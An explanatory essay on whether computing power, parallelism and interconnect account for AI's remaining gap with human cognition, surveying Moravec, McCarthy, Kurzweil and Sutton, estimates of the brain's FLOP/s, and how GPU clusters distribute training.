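# Computing power, parallelism and connectivity as the route to human-level and superhuman AI, and the human advantage in ambiguity and novelty

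## The claim that the remaining gap is a matter of computing resources

Computers passed human clerks at arithmetic in the mid-twentieth century and the world chess champion in 1997, and they have since overtaken people at many other tasks. A common view is that people still cope better with ambiguity and novelty. A common explanation is that the brain does an enormous number of things at once over an enormous number of connections, and computers have lacked the processing power, parallelism and connections to match it. On this view, more of those resources will close the gap. *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, a Nautilus essay from the years just after programs mastered the board game Go, lists creativity among the things people still did better and attributes the brain's lead to massive parallelism.

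The idea that computing resources account for the remaining gap is at least fifty years old. It combines several claims, and much of the disagreement arises because people defend one claim while their opponents attack another.

### What the resources are

Most of the systems in this debate today are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. The connection strengths make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses photographs of dogs to explain training. The strengths start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. The network processes photographs that people have labeled as containing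 a corgi or not. After each answer, the training procedure strengthens the connections that favored the correct label and weakens those that favored the wrong one. With enough photographs, the network can sort new ones without help.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that learn from text, mostly by predicting what comes next. They read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

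All of this is arithmetic, so it can be counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to build a model. Run-time compute is the number the finished model uses to answer questions, including long reasoning and repeated attempts. The difference matters because training happens once and everybody can copy the result, while every question requires new run-time compute.

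Parallelism means doing many operations, or making many attempts, at the same time. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips or, by extension, between any units working in parallel. The links matter more when the units need to exchange information as they work. For example, a thousand clerks who cannot communicate can still add up a thousand separate bills, but they cannot draft a contract together.

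### From raw power to the bitter lesson

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than the computers AI laboratories then had. He called this gap a reason for the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight. Birds and insects had long shown that flying was possible, but people who tried it with too little power for their weight found it very difficult, whereas "with enough power anything will fly." Similarly, researchers who lack computing power have to look for economical shortcuts that may not exist, while those who have it can try crude schemes, see which ones work and improve them. In his account, more power therefore also helps indirectly, by making better methods easier to find.

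Moravec also expected the power to come from many processors working at once. He imagined a million small computers and sketched a network that would let any of them message any other. The network's cost per computer would grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of computers, so going from a thousand computers to a million would only quadruple it.

John McCarthy (1976), Moravec's adviser, disagreed within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would reach human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough, though he granted that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled a joking version of McCarthy's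 position, that the field was short of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that such a view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) concluded from the history of the field that AI advances at the pace of its hardware. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at about one MIPS (a million instructions per second) because funding was tight and more groups were sharing it. After 1990 the available power doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive vehicles across the country. The timing fits his conclusion, but he also recorded that methods changed in the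 same years. Programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when machines reached 10 MIPS, and past 100 MIPS they learned unusual typestyles from examples. He likewise attributed progress in computer chess to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-tuned scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the lines of play a machine could examine.

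Parallelism is more prominent in Kurzweil's writing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that each connection in the brain performs only about 200 calculations per second, some ten million times slower than electronic circuits. He therefore attributed the brain's power to a hundred trillion connections working simultaneously, and he expected computers to become parallel too, with three-dimensional circuits. He gave dates for brain-scale hardware but called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he preferred to get the missing software by scanning and copying the brain. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time, he said that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator." He has since relied more on the arithmetic, and in an interview with Science Friday about his 2024 book, he derived his date for human-level AI, 2029,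 from a count of calculations per second.

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the best-known modern text in this line of argument, is about which methods to work on. It describes a pattern that had recurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but progress levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation eventually overtakes their approach. Sutton named two such families of method, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning. Researchers still had to develop the forms of search and learning that worked. By Sutton's own account, Go programs also needed to learn how good a position was by playing against themselves. The essay does not imply that the learning methods of 2019, or of any other year, are the last ones required.

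Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* (2025) goes further, inferring from the hardware already on order that no plateau is near. Albanie, who now works on evaluating AI systems, used to design specialized networks for computer vision, until in 2021 a simple system trained with vastly more compute beat them. This convinced him that compute drives AI progress, a view he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces to Moravec and Sutton. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post published within days, replies that enough compute is necessary but not sufficient, because language models are a limited design. It draws on Miriam Yevick's 1975 distinction between parallel processing, which suits recognizing patterns, and step-by-step symbolic processing, which suits logic. If real problems need both, a system also needs a good way of switching between them, which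 scaling up only one kind of processing will not provide.

### Three claims with different consequences

These writers are not all defending the same thing. Three claims need names of their own:

- The in-principle claim: enough computing, running the right program, could do whatever a brain does.
- The scaling claim: present methods will get there in practice if developers keep raising model size, data and compute.
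- The shortfall claim: what machines still lack today is mostly computing.

McCarthy held a stronger form of the in-principle claim than Moravec did. He thought existing machines were already big enough, so he rejected the shortfall claim. Kurzweil's 2001 essay also commits him to the in-principle claim, and he separately forecasts that the software will arrive. Albanie comes closest to holding all three claims. People who reject even the in-principle claim have to say that computation itself lacks something a mind has, which is a different dispute.

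The scaling claim and the shortfall claim are similar, but either could be true without the other. Scaling includes adding data, so present methods might reach human level mainly through more data rather than more computing. Or the gap might be due to a lack of computing, but closing it might take more than anyone can afford, so scaling would fall short in practice.

A simple calculation shows how the in-principle claim can be true while the other two fail. Kurzweil's 2024 book describes the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that built proofs by combining basic axioms. If there are ten axioms to choose from at each step and the proof takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. At one sequence per operation, a 1959 computer doing 100,000 operations per second would need about 32 million years, and a 2023 cloud machine doing 2.6 × 10¹⁹ per second would need about four seconds.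 For this problem, the shortfall claim was right. If the proof takes forty steps, the same program is still correct and would still finish, but the 2023 machine would need about 12 trillion years. Each further step multiplies the work by ten, so faster hardware helps very little, and the program needs a better way of choosing which sequences to try.

A method can also fail at any size. The Perceptron, an early neural network built by Frank Rosenblatt, had a single layer. One unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, cannot fire only when exactly one input is 1. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least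 t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1. No amount of training compute will find weights that work, because none exist. A second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and a third can subtract the second unit's output from the first's.

The later history of neural networks favors the claim about computing resources. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil in 1964 that more layers were the answer, but it took decades to get enough computing power and training examples to make networks with many layers useful. The extra layers were still necessary, because more hardware would not have helped a network with a single layer.

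A system can also have plenty of computing power but lack something else it needs. The 1992 speech recognizer that Moravec described needed hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers, and a faster processor would not have produced them. Other systems might lack memory or feedback on whether their answers are right.

### Ambiguity, novelty and creativity

A situation is ambiguous when several readings or continuations are reasonable given the available information. If a colleague writes "let's move it to next Friday" on a Wednesday, that could mean in two days or in nine. Handling this well may mean picking the likelier reading, or recognizing that both are plausible and asking. Shaastra's *One mind many ideas* says that a good reader of literature keeps several meanings in mind for a long time without choosing, and treats this tolerance of uncertainty as natural to the human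 brain.

Novelty has two senses. A task is novel when it is unlike anything the solver has trained on. For example, a guest might have to learn a card game invented by the host family after watching only a few rounds. An idea is novel when it is unlike existing ideas, such as a café owner's idea of selling soup by the spoonful. Either kind of novelty can easily occur without the other, since thinking up an unheard-of café name is a familiar kind of task, and a standard trick may be enough to solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

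The Psychologist gives the usual simple definition of a creative product as something both novel and valuable, where valuable means roughly fit for its purpose. A gardener who strips a broken umbrella and grows beans up the frame has been creative in a small way. More computing could plausibly improve one of these abilities and not another, so a single verdict on "ambiguity and novelty" would hide most of the interesting differences.

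### Evidence that would tell the claims apart

The historical record is a poor guide to whether the remaining gap is a matter of computing resources, because hardware, methods and data all improved together. Separating their effects requires comparisons in which only one of them changes.

One way to test the claim that more computing power would close the remaining gap is to train the same model design at several sizes and measure whether the ability in question improves, and how fast. Steady improvement that reaches human level at an affordable size would support the claim, and no improvement would count against it. Larger models usually also get more training data, however, so testing whether computing power alone explains the gap requires holding the data fixed. Extra data also complicates tests of novelty, because a larger training set is more likely to contain something close to the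 test task, making the task less novel than it looks.

The same comparison works with run-time compute, and McCarthy proposed a version of it in 1976. He noted that, by Moravec's own figures, the existing computer could fully process a picture of a thousand by a thousand points in 160,000 seconds (just under two days), and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only thing missing, a slow machine should be able to produce the same result, only more slowly. This is a good argument against the idea that a brute-force solution was already known, but it is weaker against Moravec's point about experiments, since someone who waits two days for each result will not compare many schemes.

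Another comparison gives two designs or training procedures the same compute budget. If the newer one does much better, the older one's shortfall was at least partly due to its method. The comparison has to be repeated at several budgets to see whether the ranking changes, because in the pattern Sutton describes, the approach that does better with little computing levels off and later falls behind.

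The last comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. If the model fails a task in one harness and passes in another, the task did not require more training compute. A better harness often lets the model work for longer, so run-time compute must be equal in both before the improvement can be attributed to the software. The programmer may also have written part of the solution into the harness, in which case part of the score is due to the programmer rather than the model.

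## How much computing the human brain does

Moravec and Kurzweil both forecast human-level AI partly by estimating how much computing the brain does and when computers would match it. Such estimates give the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's work, because the brain itself does not do arithmetic on decimal numbers and so has no FLOPs to count. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

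In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote the report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. The amount that would be enough may be far more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

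### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's cells closely enough to match the brain's performance. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds one number, the strength of the connection, to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. The FLOPs per second for the whole brain are the number of synapses, times the average number of spikes reaching each synapse per second, times the FLOPs per spike.

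| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

The number of FLOPs per spike contributes as much to the spread as the other two inputs combined, and it is the hardest to estimate. Better instruments could improve the counts of synapses and spikes, but the FLOPs per spike depend on which details of a cell matter for thinking, and neuroscientists do not know that for most of the brain. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 includes an estimated 40 FLOPs for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for anything else the simple model omits.

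Older estimates of this kind disagree mostly about the number of synapses and the firing rate. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at each of a hundred trillion connections, or 2 × 10¹⁶ per second in total, but neurons probably fire far less than 200 times per second on average. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, Kurzweil's hundred trillion connections would need only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

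A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with the very simple units used in AI, 10,000 with a common simplified model of spiking, and a million with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents across a neuron's membrane. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as before. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within this range too, though he is less sure. He guesses that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little because most are slow or imprecise.

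The largest uncertainty about firing concerns dendrites, the branching fibers on which a neuron receives most of its input. If each branch does some computing of its own, a neuron is more like a small network than a single unit. Modeling this need not take much more computation. A model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then uses 10 FLOPs to compute its output needs 1,010 FLOPs in total. If it has ten branches, each adds up 100 inputs and uses 10 FLOPs to transform the sum, and the cell body uses 10 FLOPs to add the ten results and another 10 to compute the output. The total is 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. But this assumes that the model was already doing a FLOP for every input at every time step. If it otherwise computes only when a spike arrives, and the branches need updating every millisecond, they could increase the computation a hundredfold or more.

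A 2020 experiment suggests a much higher figure. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Accurate predictions required a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Running one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. When they removed the currents from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

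Carlsmith does not give the result much weight on its own. The researchers themselves thought a smaller network might work, and they were predicting individual spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than the brain's tasks require. A system can also be hard to predict without doing much useful computing, like a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a single living neuron to classify handwritten digits. If that worked, it would be strong evidence that neurons do far more than the simple models allow.

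The mechanistic method can also greatly overestimate computing power, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to Nvidia's V100 AI chip. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked could easily make this mistake, and nobody knows how most of the brain works. Some evidence suggests that counting every synapse is too fine-grained, because about ten variables can capture most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it.

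### Estimates from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's second method starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up. Moravec used the retina, the layer of the eye that first processes an image and sends the result down about a million nerve fibers. His experience with robot vision suggested that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. Doing this ten times a second for each fiber takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which Moravec rounded up to 100,000, giving 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Scaling by neurons, synapses or energy use instead gives different multipliers, and Carlsmith's full range from Moravec's retina estimate is 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

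The retina does more than detect edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the spikes of real retinal cells need far more computing than Moravec estimated, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Part of the difference is probably that Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job, while the networks reproduce its exact signals.

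Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient program for classifying images needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then had to guess how much larger the program would need to be to classify images as reliably as people do, and what share of the brain does this work. If the program has to be 100 times larger and the share is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the whole brain comes to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and he calls his inputs "very made-up".

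The third method derives an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, a computer using the same power could do at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with current multiplying circuits, which erase around 500 bits per multiplication.

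This is not a strict limit on what it takes to match the brain, because the brain's operations may be nothing like FLOPs and a computation can in theory erase almost no bits. In practice, though, a single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. It would be surprising if a system that wasteful did more than one FLOP's worth of useful work for each of those minimum units of heat, and several of the physicists Carlsmith consulted were confident that it does not.

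The communication method, which Carlsmith covers only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, roughly estimated that a V100 moves information faster than the brain does over both short and long distances. If the same is true of computing, the brain needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts used a test in which computers follow links through a large random network. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed, and found that eight supercomputers had some 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they followed per second. At the same ratio, the brain would have between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, and neither accounts for memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, storing the brain's connection strengths alone would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s.

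Overall, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he warned that the science is "very far from settled". He relied heavily on expert opinion for these probabilities, and thought the people he interviewed were probably more sympathetic to low numbers than the field as a whole. The central estimate has changed little since then. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper that measures civilizations by their computing, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and notes that the question has no canonical answer.

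Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip it announced in 2024, at a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. One chip exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, about 45 would reach the top of his mechanistic range, and roughly 450,000 would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### Why emulating a brain costs more than matching it

Much higher estimates, such as 10²² or 10²⁵, are usually for emulating a brain, which means reproducing what goes on inside it, rather than just producing equally good outputs from the same inputs by any method. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define whole brain emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They report that recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and emulation itself have all advanced substantially since 2008.

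That was the year of *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They estimated the cost of running an emulation in real time at different levels of detail:

- A network of simplified spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- A model of the electrical state of each short stretch of every neuron would take 10²². It has 10¹⁵ such stretches, each needing 1,000 FLOPs at each of 10,000 steps per second.
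- A model that also tracks about a hundred chemicals in each small compartment would take 10²⁵.

Modeling the random behavior of single molecules would take 10⁴³ operations per second. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between simplified neurons and chemistry.

Even the cheapest of these three is ten times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The main reason is that Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, while Carlsmith charges only for the spikes. (Their own inputs, 10¹⁵ connections at 10 FLOPs and 1,000 steps per second, in fact multiply to 10¹⁹, an inconsistency Carlsmith noticed.)

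Matching the result of a mental task can take far less computing than emulating the brain that does it. A person who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses an enormous number of spikes. A computer can get the same result with a single FLOP, but to emulate the person it would have to reproduce all the spikes. Emulating one computer on another in fine detail also takes far more computing. Hobbyists simulated the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. They used a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster than the original's, but the simulated chip ran a thousand times slower than the real one, so each simulated clock cycle took about a million cycles on the computer.

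Kurzweil made the same distinction in 2005. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he estimated that emulating the brain would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, but that 10¹⁶ would be enough for programs that do the same job as each brain region. Emulation needs more computing because it copies how the brain's parts behave, which lets it work without anyone understanding how the brain thinks.

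### Hardware that arrived before the ability

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, then a fast enough computer has existed since May 2008, when Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed that speed. No program of the time could hold a general conversation or write working software from a description in plain English. A single B200 can run language models that do both, and it is about as fast as Roadrunner if we ignore the higher-precision numbers used in supercomputer ratings. Developers in 2008 therefore had enough speed to run such a model but lacked the trained model itself. This is strong evidence that raw speed does not fully explain the gap between machines and people.

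In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as the human brain has, on 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate. This came close to McCarthy's test of a slow machine, but the program generated the network's connections instead of taking them from a scan of a real brain. It generated them as needed because storing them would have taken too much memory. A computer four million times faster would have produced the same activity in real time, but there is no reason to think that the result would have been a mind.

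The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating its nervous system. Researchers have had a map of the connections between these neurons since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect but not everything about how they affect each other.

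One reply is that the brain estimates are too low. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, Roadrunner was about a million times too slow, and its failure to produce human-level AI is not evidence about whether speed is sufficient. This is possible, but the estimates would have to be far too low. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap found that the fastest supercomputers were improving tenfold every 3.7 years, which would take them from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 to 10¹⁷ around 2015. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020. So even at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the hardware came before most of the abilities.

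Training a system takes much more computing than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Suppose a brain-scale system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and learns as quickly as a person does. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so training it to an adult level once would take some 10²⁴ FLOPs. Roadrunner, which ran at about the same speed, would have needed about thirty years for this, and the developers would have had to get the design right on the first try. Present neural networks also need far more data than a person to learn many of the same things, which further increases the computing required.

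Roadrunner cost about $100 million, and AI researchers could not expect to have such a machine to themselves for years of trial and error. By 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000, so ten of them could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for around $100,000, again at lower precision. Moravec's argument about raw power suggests dating the hardware from when many groups could afford to experiment with it. By that measure, it arrived much closer in time to the abilities.

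These replies support a version of the shortfall claim, but they change what was in short supply. Computers were probably fast enough to run a brain-sized system before there was enough cheap computing to train one. Computing for training is only useful to people who also have a training method that works and the data for it.

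## Parallel processing and connections in brains and computer clusters

A total in FLOP/s doesn't show how a machine is organized. One processor doing 10¹⁵ operations a second has the same total as a billion processors doing a million each. But the billion processors are useful only if the work can be divided among them and the links between them can carry data fast enough. People who attribute the human lead to parallelism and connections are making a claim about how brains and machines are organized.

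### Neurons and their wiring

The usual figure for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains. With so few brains, the true average for men could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion neurons. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

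The number of connections is even less certain. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 synapses for each neuron in the cortex, or 1.5 × 10¹⁴ in total, and more than 150,000 kilometers of insulated nerve fiber. An older estimate in *The Human Connectome* is 10¹³ synapses for the cortex.

Recordings from living human cortex support the low firing rates that Carlsmith assumed. Electrodes typically record 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second from a neuron, according to *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, though some studies report 4 to 7.

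The signals also travel slowly. *Multiscale effects of excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis in lesioned cortical networks* gives two estimates of the median signal speed between areas of the cortex. The estimate based on delays after electrical stimulation is 3.9 meters per second, and the one based on the thickness of the fibers is 14 meters per second. A signal would take about 26 milliseconds to travel ten centimeters at the first speed and about 7 at the second. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, measured signal speeds in four major bundles of fibers in 17 people with implanted electrodes. Most connections were slow, and a few were very fast.

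### The hundred-step argument

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to argue that the brain must do most of its work in parallel. A person can name a picture in about half a second, and a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to take in signals and respond, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, pointed out that the best AI programs for such tasks needed millions of steps and were much less general.

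The argument limits the number of sequential steps, but not how much can happen within each step, when billions of neurons may be active. In 1987 an electronic switch was already about a million times faster than a neuron, so one processor could in principle have done the work of a million neurons by handling them in turn. But handling 10¹¹ neurons this way would have taken 100,000 processors, even if each neuron needed only one operation per step.

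Feldman and colleagues also concluded from this timing that the important information has to be in the pattern of connections between neurons. In a few milliseconds, a neuron can send another neuron only a few bits, which is too little to convey a complicated structure such as the meaning of a sentence. This is why they called their models "connectionist".

Later experiments lowered the estimated number of steps. People can begin to move their eyes toward a picture of an animal after 120 milliseconds, which leaves each brain region along the way only 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain*. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* concludes that a single wave of activity, moving from the eye up through the visual areas, allows at least crude recognition within 150 milliseconds. That is time for 30 steps of 5 milliseconds, and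 each neuron probably fires only once or twice.

These fastest times may not reflect full recognition, because people in such experiments know in advance what to look for and may need to detect only one telltale feature. *Top-down modulation of visual processing and knowledge after 250 ms* argues that real categorization comes later, with the help of signals sent back from higher areas to lower ones. *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization* similarly concludes that finding an object's exact position in a demanding scene requires this feedback. Half a second leaves time for some feedback. The argument also applies only to quick tasks, since someone who spends an hour puzzling over a contract has time for 720,000 steps.

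Modern neural networks roughly fit the hundred-step limit. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each token passes through them in order, and each layer performs a few operations that must run in sequence. Machines can now combine few steps with a great deal of work per step, as the brain does.

### A computer cluster in the same terms

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which do thousands of multiplications at once. A cluster is a large group of GPUs connected by a network. Each GPU has only a few direct links, but they lead to switches that can pass a message on to any other GPU. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses 9 microseconds as a reasonable value for latency, the delay before a message arrives. The table is based on that latency and a chip speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

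| | Brain | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 60 to 100 billion neurons | Over 100,000 GPUs in the largest training systems |
| Direct links per unit | About 7,000 in the cortex | A few, leading to shared switches |
| Delay between distant units | About 10 milliseconds | About 9 microseconds |
| Work one unit does during the delay | On average, about a hundredth of a spike | About 18 billion FLOPs |

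Relative to how fast their units work, the brain has much better connections than the cluster. Messages in the cluster arrive about a thousand times sooner than signals in the brain, but a GPU could do billions of operations while waiting for one. A neuron's signal usually arrives long before the neuron fires again.

Larger clusters have longer delays. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network at Meta that joins several nearby buildings. The delay between two GPUs is 7 times longer when they are in different racks than when they share one, 15 times longer when they are in different zones of a building, and 30 times longer when they are in different buildings. The links between zones also have less capacity, so if every GPU sent data to another zone at full speed, the network could carry only about 36% of it.

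Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 was second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third with 824. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top sites could easily be wrong. At 20 watts per brain, New Carlisle's capacity would power about 50 million brains. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, a site is not necessarily a single machine, because it can run many separate jobs and Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one data center whether or not a network joins them.

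### How thousands of chips share one training run

Large language models train on text in batches. After the model makes predictions for a batch, the training program works backward through the layers to calculate how changing each parameter would affect the error. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is called the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust the parameters before the next batch.

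Training a large model takes more than one chip. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, estimate that a single GPU would need more than three years to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes just to store them at two bytes each, and training often needs four to ten times that.

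The simplest solution is to give each GPU a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Avesani and colleagues work through an example with 128 million parameters and eight GPUs, in which each GPU handles 65,536 of the batch's 524,288 tokens. The GPUs then combine their gradients so that all eight copies change in the same way. If each GPU sent its whole 256-megabyte gradient to the other seven, it would send about 1.8 gigabytes.

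Arranging the GPUs in a ring means sending much less data. Each one sends an eighth of its gradient to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Once the sums are complete, the GPUs pass them around the ring again. Each GPU sends only 448 megabytes in total, and the figure stays below 512 however many GPUs join. However, a ring of 1,024 GPUs needs 2,046 rounds. A tree would need about 20, but the links near its root can become overloaded.

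If the model does not fit on one GPU, developers can split its layers across several. One GPU runs the first few layers, another runs the next few, and so on, like an assembly line. Each GPU sends its results to the next and later receives gradients back from it. Most of the GPUs would sit idle if the whole batch moved through together, so developers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another.

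They can also split the matrices, the tables of parameters inside each layer. Each GPU multiplies by its own part of the table, and the GPUs have to add up their partial results before the layer can continue. This happens several times in every layer.

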